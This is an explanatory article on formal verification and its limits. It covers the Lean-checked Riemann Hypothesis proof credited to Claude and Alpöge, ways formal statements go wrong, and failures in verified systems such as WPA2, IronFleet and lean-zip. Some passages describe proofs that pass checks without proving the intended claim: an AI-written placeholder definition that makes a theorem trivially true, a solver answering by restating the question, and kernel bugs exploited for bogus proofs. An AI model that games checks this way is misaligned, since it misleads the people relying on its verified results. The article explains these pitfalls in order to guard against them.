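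*SeVerus* (Silva, Afonso and colleagues, 2026) measured how much ready-made lemmas had helped agents on earlier tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 had reportedly solved 93.9% of an older set of 849 Verus tasks that supplies these lemmas, at an average cost of $13.65 per task. *SeVerus* took six verified Rust projects and removed the lemmas step by step, until the agent had only the target and its specification. With $5 per attempt, the strongest agent tested, using models that included GPT-6 Sol, proved 52 of 60 targets with no lemmas supplied, but it could reliably solve only 35% of all the steps. The share of steps is lower because most targets need only a few lemmas, while a handful need a great many. One target had 894 steps, and the failures were concentrated in long chains like that.

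When a prover fails, it is often hard to tell why. Ganguly and colleagues had nearly exhausted the existing benchmarks, so they made new tasks by translating Rust solutions to programming puzzles into Lean and having an AI agent write specifications for them. Given half an hour for each of 2,000 of these statements, the system that had resolved every Verina task proved 1,054. It did best on specifications about edge cases (84%) and worst on those that gave a full contract for the program (31%). It neither proved nor refuted 943 statements. Some of those may be false because the specification is wrong, and others may be provable with more time. Gödel's theorem allows that a few have no proof in Lean at all, but for programming puzzles that is the least likely explanation.

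## How can a valid proof settle the wrong mathematical question?

A checker can accept a proof of a statement that is not the one people had in mind. This should happen least in mathematics, because most famous conjectures fit in a sentence, mathematicians have long agreed on what the words mean, and there is no hardware to model. The largest test so far came in November 2026, with a proof far too long for anyone to read.

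On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that Bernhard Riemann made in 1859. He posted a four-page note and a Lean library, which has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). The Hindustan Times reports that Alpöge admitted he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his own summary of them "might make zero sense". So the case for believing him rested on software and on one line of Lean that people could read.

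### The Riemann Hypothesis in one line

For a complex number s whose real part is greater than 1, the zeta function is the infinite sum ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … Riemann extended it to every other complex number except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. His hypothesis is that every other zero has real part 1/2. Mathlib's version, which Google DeepMind's *Riemann Hypothesis and its generalizations* prints beside a plain-English reading, fits on one line. Here it is clause by clause, with a comment after each double hyphen that is not part of the statement:

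```lean
∀ (s : ℂ),                         -- take any complex number s
  riemannZeta s = 0 →              -- suppose zeta is zero there
  (¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) →   -- and s is none of −2, −4, −6, …
  s ≠ 1 →                          -- and s is not 1 either
  s.re = 1 / 2                     -- then its real part is one half
```

Each arrow means "if the condition before it holds, then", so the line applies to s only when s meets all three conditions.

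The condition `riemannZeta s = 0` picks out the zeros. It is the shortest condition but has the most content, because `riemannZeta` is only a name for a function defined in other Mathlib files. Someone who reads this line without reading those files has not checked that it concerns the zeta function.

The next condition excludes the trivial zeros. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so −2 × (n + 1) gives −2, −4, −6 and so on. Without this condition the statement would be false, since −2 is a zero and its real part is −2. Writing −2 × n instead would also exclude 0, but this would not change the statement's meaning, because ζ(0) is −1/2.

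The zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must return something for every input of its type, so Mathlib assigns it a value there. Mathlib's statement of the Riemann Hypothesis excludes this point with the condition `s ≠ 1`, which would look pointless to a mathematician. If the assigned value were 0, then without the condition 1 would count as a zero with real part 1, and the formal hypothesis would be false for a reason unrelated to primes. The assigned value is about −0.98, so the condition is unnecessary, but one has to calculate the value to know that.

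The conclusion, `s.re = 1 / 2`, means that the real part of s is one half. It has this meaning because `s.re` is a real number, so Lean treats `1 / 2` as division of real numbers. With natural numbers, Lean's division rounds down, so `1 / 2` is 0.

A reader must still check that `riemannZeta` is the zeta function. Mathlib contains proofs that `riemannZeta` equals the infinite sum wherever the real part of s is greater than 1, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. By a standard theorem of complex analysis, only one function has both properties. So a reader who trusts those two short statements can ignore how the library builds the function, an advantage that a payroll system lacks. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) also describes a proof of Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions that uses the wider family of functions to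 which zeta belongs. That proof would probably have exposed a seriously wrong definition.

### What the Lean and Mathlib communities checked

A day after Alpöge's announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in a joint statement, which IT之家 quotes in full in *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026). They used four criteria from a Xena Project blog post dated eight days before the announcement: the theorem's statement is correct, the library compiles, the library proves that statement, and the proof is valid.

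For the first, they relied on the fact that the definition was already in Mathlib and that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. This matters because neither Alpöge nor Claude wrote the statement he proved. Other people had written it before anyone had a proof to fit it to.

Dozens of people compiled the library and got the same file of raw proof data. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* describes a rebuild on a machine with no network connection that reproduced the 61.5-billion-byte file exactly.

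The third criterion guards against a problem that is easy to miss in a library of this size. Lean lets authors reuse names, so a file can contain this:

```lean
namespace Draft
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop := True
theorem main : RiemannHypothesis := trivial
end Draft
```

Inside `Draft`, the name `RiemannHypothesis` refers to the new definition, which is just "true". The theorem looks right, and the kernel correctly accepts it. This can happen without any dishonesty, because an AI system that writes thousands of files may define a simplified placeholder early on and never replace it. A person would spot the placeholder in four lines of code but would probably miss it in 17 million.

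To rule this out, the communities wrote a separate file that contains only the statement and imports only Mathlib. Two independent programs, comparator and the compare mode of a checker called con-leche, confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's library is identical to the one in that file. People therefore need to read only one line and the definitions it depends on, instead of 17 million lines, but the programs can't establish that this line expresses what Riemann meant.

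The last criterion covers the proof itself, including the axioms it assumes. Lean has three usual axioms. One makes equivalent propositions equal, one allows choosing an element from any non-empty type, and one governs how equivalent objects are grouped together. An author may add others. If the Riemann Hypothesis itself were added as an axiom, a proof of it would only need to cite that axiom. HeadTopics reports that MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who kept a public log of the checks, found that the library's five main theorems depend only on the three usual axioms.

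Sutherland also ran checkers written independently of Lean's own kernel. One, nanoda, accepted the proof in just under 28 minutes, and another, con-leche, took 3 minutes 15 seconds. A third, lean4lean, at first ran out of allotted steps on five of the 175,187 files, but accepted them once he raised the limit. These checks reduce the real risk that a bug in one kernel let an error through. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits showed a bogus proof of that theorem that appeared as checked in Lean 4.33.1. The bug affected every stable version up to that one, and Lean's developers have since patched it.

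The joint statement describes formal proofs, relative to set theory, that neither con-leche nor another checker, con-ron, can accept a false proof. Both ran on the exported proof data rather than on Lean source files, because source files can execute code while they compile, and malicious code could interfere with the checking.

Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers have unnoticed bugs. That is fair about the proof, but the checkers all check the same formal statement. If that statement had misstated the problem, they would all still have accepted the proof.

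Sutherland's most interesting check tests the statement by looking at whether the proof also yields other propositions known to be equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis. Guy Robin showed in 1984 that the hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that, for every whole number n above 5,040, the divisors of n add up to less than e^γ · n · ln ln n, where γ is about 0.577. Robin's inequality does not involve the zeta function, so if someone had defined that function wrongly, a derivation of the inequality from the formal hypothesis would very likely fail. This check is like looking at the output of the sorting program and noticing that the numbers are missing.

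### Where the Riemann proof stands

Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two shorter versions, of about 300,000 and 76,000 lines. According to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking the shorter of the two on November 26 and found no errors. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports quibbles about terminology and technical points, but no documented error that would undermine the proof. MathWorld, a standard online reference, now describes the hypothesis as proved.

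The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on November 22. *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (unwire.hk, 2026) explains that the institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The delay doesn't suggest any doubt about the statement. Whether a proof that nobody yet understands is enough is a separate question about what remains for people to do.

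The larger claim needs more careful reading. In a note quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge wrote that the method also resolves the "so-called Generalized Riemann Hypothesis", a name mathematicians use for more than one statement. The version the checkers accepted covers Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that track primes in arithmetic progressions. Unwire.hk notes that it does not cover every broader conjecture about L-functions. A newspaper reader cannot tell from the word "generalized" which version is meant.

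On November 29, Axiom Math announced an extension to the zeta functions of certain number systems beyond the ordinary whole numbers. Root.cz reports that this formalization compiles and uses three added axioms, each standing for a theorem from the published literature. The kernel accepts these axioms without proof, so someone still has to confirm that each one matches its theorem. If an axiom is slightly stronger than its source, the proof may be valid but leave the result unproved. The Lean text that people must read correctly now includes three axioms as well as the original line, but it is still very short.

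### Navier–Stokes and the outside force

The Millennium problem about the Navier–Stokes equations shows that a statement can be faithful to the official question and still miss what many people wanted to know. For a fluid of constant density the equations are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f,  ∇ · u = 0,

where u is the fluid's velocity at each place and time, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity and f is an outside force such as stirring. The second equation means that the fluid cannot be compressed. In the official description, Charles Fefferman asked for a proof of any one of four statements:

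| Statement | Where the fluid is | Outside force | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All of space | None | Every smooth starting flow stays smooth forever |
| B | A box that repeats in all directions | None | Every smooth starting flow stays smooth forever |
| C | All of space | Any smooth force that fades quickly enough | Some starting flow and some force lead to breakdown |
| D | A repeating box | Any smooth force that fades quickly enough over time | Some starting flow and some force lead to breakdown |

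The proof that OpenAI announced in September 2026 establishes C and D. It does not establish that A and B are false, although anyone who reads the four statements as two yes-or-no questions will conclude that it does. The opposite of A is "some starting flow breaks down with no force", while C is "some starting flow breaks down with some force". The opposite of A implies C, because no force is a permitted choice of force, but the converse does not hold. A and C could therefore both be true, as far as this proof shows.

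Many specialists cared mainly about the case without a force, and the equation makes it fairly easy to see why. Suppose you want a fluid to blow up, meaning that its speed becomes infinite at some moment. If a force is allowed, you can design a flow u that does this, put it into the equation, and call whatever is left over the force f, so that the equation holds by construction. It is very hard to keep f smooth up to and through the moment when u stops being smooth, but you can choose f to push the fluid exactly where you need it.

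Without a force, the fluid has only the kinetic energy it started with, and viscosity steadily drains it. To blow up, the fluid would have to concentrate this shrinking energy into an ever smaller region. When people ask if Navier–Stokes "breaks", they usually mean whether the equations allow this.

A proof of C answers the official problem, since Fefferman's text has allowed a force since 2000. Nobody mistranslated the problem. If there was a gap between statement and intent, it was in the English text, and it mattered little while nobody could prove any of the four statements.

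On the same day as the Riemann announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper that claims blow-up with no outside force. If the proof holds, the result is stronger than OpenAI's, as Understanding AI says. For a fluid that fills all of space, it would both refute A and prove C, with the force set to zero.

The proof for the unforced Navier–Stokes case is less well established than the Riemann proof. It depends on a numerical certificate, a record of calculations that others can use to confirm the bounds the proof needs. The Hindustan Times reported in late November that the paper's repository listed this certificate as not yet released. It also reported that nobody outside the team had confirmed that the formal statement matches the real problem. The newspaper wrongly said the same about the Riemann proof's formal statement, because the Lean and Mathlib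 communities had published that check on November 21. No such check has appeared for Navier–Stokes, so the result for the unforced case is still unconfirmed.

A third Millennium problem has produced a dispute in the other direction. On October 26 OpenAI announced a proof of the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, which underlies the physics of the forces inside atomic nuclei, and described the proof as part of the prize problem about that theory. The blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* objects that the official description, by Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten, rules out this kind of proof: "We specifically exclude weak-existence (compactness) as the solution to the existence part". A compactness argument takes a sequence of approximate theories and shows that some of them approach a limit, but leaves open what the limit is like. Jaffe and Witten would accept such an argument only with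 further results about the limit, such as a mass gap, which means that the lightest particle in the theory has a mass above zero.

The post's objection is specific and anyone can check it against the official text, though the post is hostile throughout and its author admits to speculating about results that OpenAI had not yet released. If the objection is right, the Lean proof may be valid and still not be part of the prize problem, because Jaffe and Witten foresaw the easier reading and excluded it. Fefferman's text, by contrast, did not exclude forces.

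### How small errors change a theorem

Most misstatements are more mundane. They come from a line of Lean that looks right but means something else, and they tend to take one of a few forms.

The simplest is a set of conditions that contradict one another. This theorem has the Riemann Hypothesis as its conclusion, and Lean accepts the two-step proof:

```lean
theorem rh_if (n : ℕ) (h₁ : n < 3) (h₂ : 5 < n) : RiemannHypothesis := by
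  exfalso
  omega
```

No number is both below 3 and above 5, so the theorem is vacuous. The contradiction is easy to see here, but in a real statement the two conditions may be ten lines apart and use definitions from different files, and the contradiction may appear only after some calculation. An added axiom can cause the same problem on a larger scale. If it contradicts the other axioms, any statement can be proved using it, including the negation of the one the author wanted.

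Other errors come from the values that Lean's libraries assign where ordinary mathematics has none. Division by zero returns 0, and subtraction of natural numbers stops at 0:

```lean
example : ∃ x : ℝ, 1 / x = 0 := ⟨0, by simp⟩

example : ∃ x y : ℕ, 0 < x ∧ 0 < y ∧ x^2 - 2*y^2 = 0 :=
  ⟨1, 1, by norm_num⟩
```

One valid proof shows that some real number has the reciprocal 0. Another looks like a refutation of the fact that the square root of 2 is irrational. If x² − 2y² = 0 had a solution in positive whole numbers, x/y would be the square root of 2. Lean accepts x = 1, y = 1 as a solution because it defines 1 − 2 as 0 for natural numbers. With integers, 1 − 2 is −1, so the false solution disappears.

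Lean is still consistent under these conventions, but the usual laws carry extra conditions. For example, (a / b) × b = a requires b to be nonzero. They also let people write a / b without proving each time that b is nonzero. But whoever writes a statement must remember the conventions, and mathematicians aren't in the habit of doing so because they wouldn't consider 1/0 on paper.

Quantifiers, the words "for every" and "there is", cause errors when someone puts them in the wrong order. Suppose that f counts something and the conjecture is that f(n) grows at most in proportion to n:

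```lean
def Intended (f : ℕ → ℕ) : Prop := ∃ C : ℕ, ∀ n : ℕ, f n ≤ C * (n + 1)
def Written  (f : ℕ → ℕ) : Prop := ∀ n : ℕ, ∃ C : ℕ, f n ≤ C * (n + 1)
```

The first statement requires a single constant C that works for every n. The second lets C depend on n, so one can always choose C = f(n). It is therefore true of every function, including 2ⁿ, which grows far faster than n. Mathematicians often leave the order of the quantifiers unclear in speech ("f(n) is at most a constant times n") and rely on the listener to infer it.

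A wrong definition is harder to see, because the theorem that uses it can be perfect. Many people would define a prime as a number divisible only by 1 and itself:

```lean
def IsPrime (p : ℕ) : Prop := ∀ d : ℕ, d ∣ p → d = 1 ∨ d = p
```

This definition makes 1 a prime. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and under this definition 8 can be written as 1 + 7. The conjecture is then weaker, because it holds automatically for any even number that is one more than a prime, and a proof of it would not settle the modern version. Christian Goldbach himself counted 1 as a prime in 1742, so a historian might prefer this definition.

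Some open problems ask for an answer as well as a proof, and formalizing them allows a kind of failure that doesn't occur on paper. For example, a formal version of "which numbers n have property P?" leaves a blank for the answer and asks for a proof that the blank equals the set of all n with property P. A solver can fill the blank with "the set of all n with property P" and prove the equality in one word. A mathematician wouldn't accept this as an answer, but no one has found a formal condition that separates an informative answer from a restatement of the question, so a person has to judge which one the solver has given.

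### An Erdős problem with an easy reading

Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand problems, often stated in a sentence or two. In November 2025 the mathematician Boris Alexeev gave one that had been open for decades, number 124, to Harmonic's theorem prover Aristotle, which produced a Lean proof within hours. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, then explained that Erdős had stated the problem in several papers, omitting an important condition from some of them. Aristotle had solved the version without that condition.

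The easy version starts with some whole numbers, all at least 3, such as 3, 4 and 7. If you subtract 1 from each and add up the reciprocals, you must get at least 1. Here 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 is exactly 1. The question is whether you can write every large enough number as a sum of powers of 3, powers of 4 and powers of 7, using each power at most once.

If you may use the zeroth powers, each of which is 1, the proof takes a paragraph. The available powers, in order, are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27 and so on. By an old result called Brown's criterion, you can reach every positive whole number if the list begins with 1 and no entry exceeds the sum of all earlier entries by more than 1. Let N be any later entry. For a base d, the powers of d below N add up to at least (N − 1)/(d − 1), by the formula for a geometric series. Adding this over all the bases gives at least (N − 1) times the sum of the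 reciprocals 1/(d − 1). That sum is at least 1, so the earlier entries total at least N − 1, as the criterion requires.

The harder version excludes the smallest power of each base, which is 1, and requires that the bases have no common factor. Excluding the 1s lowers the total by 1 for each base, so the inequality, which held with no margin, fails. Brown's criterion then no longer applies, and the problem is hard again.

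Alexeev's result was valid, and the formal statement matched a version that Erdős had published. The result also usefully exposed an ambiguity that number theorists had overlooked. But someone who heard only that an AI had solved an Erdős problem with a proof checked in Lean would have been badly misled about how hard it was. Reading the old papers corrected that impression.

### Finding a bad statement before someone proves it

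Most of Mathlib comes with proofs, and writing a proof tests a definition fairly well. If a lemma that should be easy turns out to be unprovable, the definition is probably wrong. Open conjectures don't get this test, because nobody can prove them yet. They make up most of Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's public collection of unsolved problems in Lean.

Google DeepMind's entry for the Riemann Hypothesis shows the two simplest protections against formalizing the wrong statement. The entry puts an ordinary English version and references to the literature next to the Lean text, so a reader can compare them on one page. It also reuses Mathlib's definition, so everybody who works on the zeta function in Lean indirectly tests that definition.

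The generalized hypothesis on the same page is easier to misstate, because it requires defining the trivial zeros of each Dirichlet L-function. The simplest L-function for the modulus 2 is ζ(s) × (1 − 2⁻ˢ). It has all the zeros of ζ, but the second factor adds others with real part 0, such as one at about 9.06i. Mathematicians usually avoid these extra zeros by considering only "primitive" functions, which leaves this one out, or only zeros whose real part is strictly between 0 and 1. Someone who copied the pattern from the Riemann Hypothesis and excluded only certain negative integers for every L-function would have written a false statement, which a prover could easily refute without settling the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis itself.

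Contributors to Formal Conjectures can also add small test theorems next to a new definition, such as a proof that 7 satisfies a definition of "prime" and 1 does not. For a theorem with several conditions, the most useful test is an example that meets them all, because one such example shows that the theorem is not vacuous. The Lean community's guide *Did you prove it?* is for people who believe they have proved something. It begins with basic checks, such as whether the project compiles and whether Lean is checking the proof at all.

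How often formal statements are wrong depends heavily on who has checked them. MiniF2F is a set of 488 competition problems that researchers had used for years to compare theorem provers. When Azim Ospanov, Farzan Farnia and Roozbeh Yousefzadeh compared its Lean statements with the original wording in 2025, they found discrepancies in more than half. Many were simplifications rather than outright errors. For example, a contest problem may require finding a number, while the Lean version supplies it and requires only a proof that it is correct. Still, these are school-level problems on which many research groups had reported scores. By contrast, experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted Mathlib's one line about the zeta function, so its reliability is a poor guide to that of miniF2F's statements.

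AI provers make some of these errors easier to find. A team can ask a prover to refute each new statement, and it will often refute a false one quickly, as Harmonic's system did with 23 false statements in the programming benchmark Verina. A refutation gives people a reason to check the statement, but they still have to work out whether it reflects a mistake in the formalization or a real counterexample to the conjecture.

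A statement that is true but too easy gives no such signal, because a proof of it looks like success. Until recently, if a program solved a famous open problem in an hour, people assumed the statement was wrong, and they were usually right. That assumption has been less reliable since the autumn of 2026, because AI systems have now proved some famous conjectures that were stated correctly. A quick proof of an open problem may be a discovery, or the statement may be missing a condition, and the only way to tell is to read the statement.

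## Why do proven-correct programs still fail?

A verified program runs on a processor, exchanges messages with other machines and calls code that its authors didn't write, so it can fail even when its proof is valid and someone has read the specification carefully. Sometimes nobody thought to specify the property that mattered, or the proof relied on a false assumption about the program's environment. In other cases the fault was in unproved code nearby, or engineers had carried over a requirement from an older machine.

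### A Wi-Fi key installed twice

When a phone joins a Wi-Fi network that uses the security standard WPA2, it exchanges four messages with the access point (usually a router). Both already hold a secret, which in a home network comes from the Wi-Fi password. This *4-way handshake* gives them a fresh key for the session:

1. The access point sends a random number.
2. The phone picks a random number of its own, computes the session key from the secret and both numbers, and sends its number back.
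3. The access point computes the same key and sends message 3, which also contains a key for broadcast traffic.
4. The phone confirms with message 4 and installs the session key, which means that it starts encrypting data with it.

*A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (He, Sundararajan and colleagues, 2005) proved that the WPA2 handshake was secure, and nobody found a weakness in the handshake for 14 years after its introduction in 2003. Then Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed how to read WPA2 traffic without knowing the password.

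Radio messages often get lost. Vanhoef's *Key Reinstallation Attacks* explains that if message 4 doesn't arrive, the access point sends message 3 again, and the standard requires the phone to accept it. An attacker who imitates the access point on another radio channel can get between the two and block message 4. By then the phone has installed the key and begun to send data. When message 3 arrives again, the phone reinstalls the same key.

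That would be harmless if installing a key didn't also reset a counter. The key and the counter determine a string of bits, which the phone combines with each packet's data to encrypt it. The counter is called a nonce because the phone must use each value only once. Two packets with the same key and counter value get the same string, so anyone who knows what one of them contained can work out the other.

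The attack on WPA2's handshake does not contradict the proof, which established that the session key stays secret and that the phone and the access point are really talking to each other. Both remained true during the attack, since the attacker never learns the key. But the model used in the proof did not include when a device installs the key. Cryptographers had also proved that WPA2's main encryption method is secure as long as no counter value repeats under the same key, but nobody had proved that the handshake prevented such repeats.

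*A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) describes the 2005 work as proof sketches, which are less rigorous than a proof checked by a proof assistant's kernel. But such a check would not have helped, because the attack doesn't exploit a mistake in the reasoning.

Windows and iOS violated the standard by not accepting a repeated message 3, which protected them from this attack, though not from a related one on the broadcast key. Some Linux and Android versions were much more vulnerable because they installed an all-zero key. Vanhoef thinks this happened because the standard suggests erasing the key from memory after installing it, so the second installation used the erased key.

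The first fixes also failed. Vanhoef and Piessens proposed one, the standards body adopted a slightly different one, and in 2018 the two researchers bypassed both. Cremers and colleagues then built the first formal model detailed enough to show the attacks. It included key installation and a power-saving mode that had seemed irrelevant to security. They also had to drop the usual assumption that an attacker can decrypt a message only with the key. Under that assumption, repeating a counter value does no damage, so even a model that included key installation would have missed the attack. In the new model, they proved that certain fixes are enough to keep the keys secret.

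### A network that repeats itself

A distributed system keeps copies of the same data on several servers, so that the service survives when one of them crashes. The protocols that keep the copies consistent are notoriously hard to implement. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. They read the code, tested it and spent more than eight months looking for errors, and they found 16 bugs:

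| Location of the bug | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 0 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Protocol | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One of Chapar's bugs shows how a false assumption about the network can undo a correct proof. Chapar promises *causal consistency*, which means that anyone who sees an effect can also see its cause. Its algorithm relies on a network that delivers every message exactly once. But its servers sent each other updates by UDP, a simple internet protocol that can lose packets or deliver them twice. Fonseca and colleagues broke the promise as follows:

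1. Client A stores the value "NA" under a key, and then replaces it with "Request".
2. Client B reads "Request" and stores "Reply" under another key.
3. The network delivers the packet with A's first update again, and a server applies it a second time, putting "NA" back.
4. Client C reads "Reply", looks for the request that caused it, and finds "NA".

A lost packet could be worse, because the server that missed it would never show that update to its clients and might hold back later updates that depended on it.

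Verdi, a system meant to survive crashes, had a similar problem with disks. After every 1,000 events, a server saved a snapshot of its data, but it erased the old snapshot before the new one was safely on the disk. A crash between the two steps lost the data.

Another Verdi server crashed inside code generated from the verified part. A server that had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind asked it for the missing entries, and the function that collected them ran out of stack memory, the working space a program uses for nested calls. The function was correct, but the proof didn't account for memory.

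If a client's request arrives twice, the server should carry it out only once. IronFleet's code did this, but its specification didn't require it. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the safeguard by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they knew about the gap and that their definition of consistency didn't include this property, and they added a comment to the code to make that clear. Fonseca and colleagues still count the gap as a bug because most people who use such a library would expect the property. So two groups of experts took "consistency" to guarantee different things.

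The bugs clustered where verified code meets unverified code, often in a few hundred lines. This pattern is partly a result of the study's scope, which excluded the operating system and the hardware.

### The code around and underneath the proof

Two mistakes outside the verifier's logic made IronFleet's tools accept every program, including ones that asserted something false. The verifier relied on a prover that couldn't start, because somebody had packaged the 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries. For each file, the verifier therefore printed a line reporting zero errors, then another reporting that the prover had crashed. The build tool read only the first line, so it accepted the file and built the program.

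A more recent case is lean-zip, a compression library that ten AI agents wrote and verified in Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. That is mainly what people want from compression, but a library that returned its input unchanged in both directions would also satisfy the theorem. The theorem also applies only to data that lean-zip itself compressed, not to a file that an attacker has built by hand.

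The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the library with such files. The author removed the theorems and documentation because the AI agent Claude might give up early if it knew the code was verified. Claude ran about 106 million tests with malformed inputs in roughly 19 hours and found two bugs.

The more serious bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes of memory. The malicious file was only 156 bytes long but declared a size of 2^64 − 1, the largest number that fits in 64 bits. Adding 24 exceeded that limit, so the sum wrapped around to 23. The runtime reserved 23 bytes and then tried to read far more data into them, which can overwrite adjacent memory. Lean's developers (2026) fixed this in version 4.29.1, released on April 14, so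 that such a request now causes an out-of-memory error.

The other bug was in a part of lean-zip that nobody had proved anything about, the code that reads the structure of a zip file. This code requested the amount of memory listed in the file without comparing it with the file's actual size, so a tiny file could crash the program. The ordinary unzip program makes this comparison.

All of this depends on the kernel, and Lean's kernel has had bugs too, including the one behind Trail of Bits' bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. On July 25, 2026, someone published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. According to Openwall (2026), Lean's kernel and the independent checker nanoda both accepted the disproof. Three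 days later a researcher traced it to a kernel bug. The exploit needed no added axioms and worked at Lean's strictest setting. An honest author would be unlikely to hit such a bug by accident, but the episode means that agreement between two checkers is weaker evidence than it appears.

### A requirement from the previous rocket

A proof that its software met its specification would probably not have saved Ariane 5, a European rocket that broke up on its first flight on June 4, 1996. Nobody had formally verified the software. *Defending the Loop* (Pesce, 2026) recounts how the system that tracked the rocket's motion tried to convert a 64-bit number into a 16-bit integer. The conversion failed because the number was larger than 32,767, the maximum for such an integer. The backup unit ran the same software and had failed in the same way about 50 milliseconds earlier. The flight computer then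 read diagnostic output as flight data and commanded a violent correction. About 37 seconds after ignition, the rocket veered off course and broke apart, along with the four satellites on board.

The backup was there in case a component broke, and it was no protection against an error in software that both units shared.

Engineers had considered this conversion, deliberately left it unprotected, and documented the decision. They had designed the software for Ariane 4, which flew a gentler path on which the number could never get so large. The calculation that produced the number served no purpose after Ariane 5 left the ground, but nobody had removed it. Nobody had put Ariane 5's flight path into the specification either.

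Pesce proposes writing assumptions into the specification as explicit ranges. A specification might require the software to work for any velocity up to a limit and, above that limit, to fail safely and report the problem. Anyone who reused the software would then have to prove that the new rocket stayed within the limit. Pesce argues that this proof would have failed months before the flight.

I think that is right if the people doing the proof have the new rocket's data. Ariane 5's flight path was missing from the specification, so they could not have compared it with the limit. Writing down the range makes a forgotten assumption easier to notice, but somebody still has to supply the facts about the new rocket. The official inquiry found that realistic tests of the whole system would have exposed the fault, and Pesce accepts this. Such tests use real-world data, so they can reveal a false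 premise that a proof would take as given.

### How well did the proved parts hold up?

These failures could leave the impression that verification doesn't achieve much. The same studies suggest otherwise.

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs from three years of testing compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. Every compiler they tested, including the verified compiler CompCert, crashed on some valid programs and silently translated others into wrong machine code. Fonseca and colleagues attribute 11 of the bugs to CompCert. The average across the 11 compilers was about 30, so by this count CompCert did better than average, but not spectacularly so. The counts also depend on how much testing each compiler received.

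A compiler's middle end rewrites a program to make it faster. Yang and colleagues found bugs in that stage in every compiler they tested except CompCert, whose proof covers it. The bugs they found in CompCert were in its front end, which had not been proved correct. By early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no wrong translations, after about six years of processor time, according to a passage from the paper quoted in *a clever way to find compiler bugs (2019)*.

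The results for distributed systems are similar. Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs in the three verified prototypes. They then sampled 555 confirmed bug reports from one year of four widely used unverified systems. Twelve concerned the protocol, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems do much more and have far more users to notice bugs.

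The sample also shows that verifying the protocol would protect only a small part of a real product. The 12 protocol bugs are about 2% of the reports, while 230 reports involve storage on individual servers and 160 involve management tools, together 70%. A protocol bug may do more damage than most of the others, so the 2% may understate the benefit of verification, but a company that verified only its protocol would still have nearly as many bugs to fix.

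The 106 million runs of lean-zip produced no memory errors in the code that Lean generated from the library. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes how AI agents repeatedly rewrote lean-zip to make it faster, while Lean rechecked the proof after each change. In one benchmark, lean-zip compressed 212 megabytes in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 seconds for a Rust implementation, although other libraries were still faster and lean-zip used more memory.

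Fonseca and colleagues offer a good explanation for why proved code holds up. In ordinary software, a single programming mistake can cause a failure. Verified code can violate a proved property only if the code contains a mistake and a second mistake, in the specification or the tools, happens to hide it. That rarely happens if the mistakes are independent. They are less independent when the same person or AI model writes both the code and the specification, because one misunderstanding can enter both.

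### Where seL4's proof stops

Proving more of a system can prevent some bugs, but not all. IronFleet had the fewest unverified components of the three distributed systems, and it was the only one with no bugs in its connections to the network and disk. All its known bugs were in the specification and the tools.

Extending a proof can replace one assumption with another. In 2009, the proof for the operating-system kernel seL4 covered its C code, but users still had to trust the compiler that turned the C into machine code. The project later extended the proof to the machine code on some types of processor. Users of those processors no longer have to trust the compiler, but they must trust a mathematical model of what each machine instruction does.

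Pesce notes that the seL4 project itself lists its assumptions and claims no absolute guarantee. The main ones behind the original proof are these:

- The processor and memory work as the model describes, so the proof does not cover faulty, overheated or tampered hardware.
- Devices that can write to memory without going through the processor are switched off, trustworthy or held back by other hardware.
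- The short passages written directly in assembly language are correct, as is the handling of the processor's caches.
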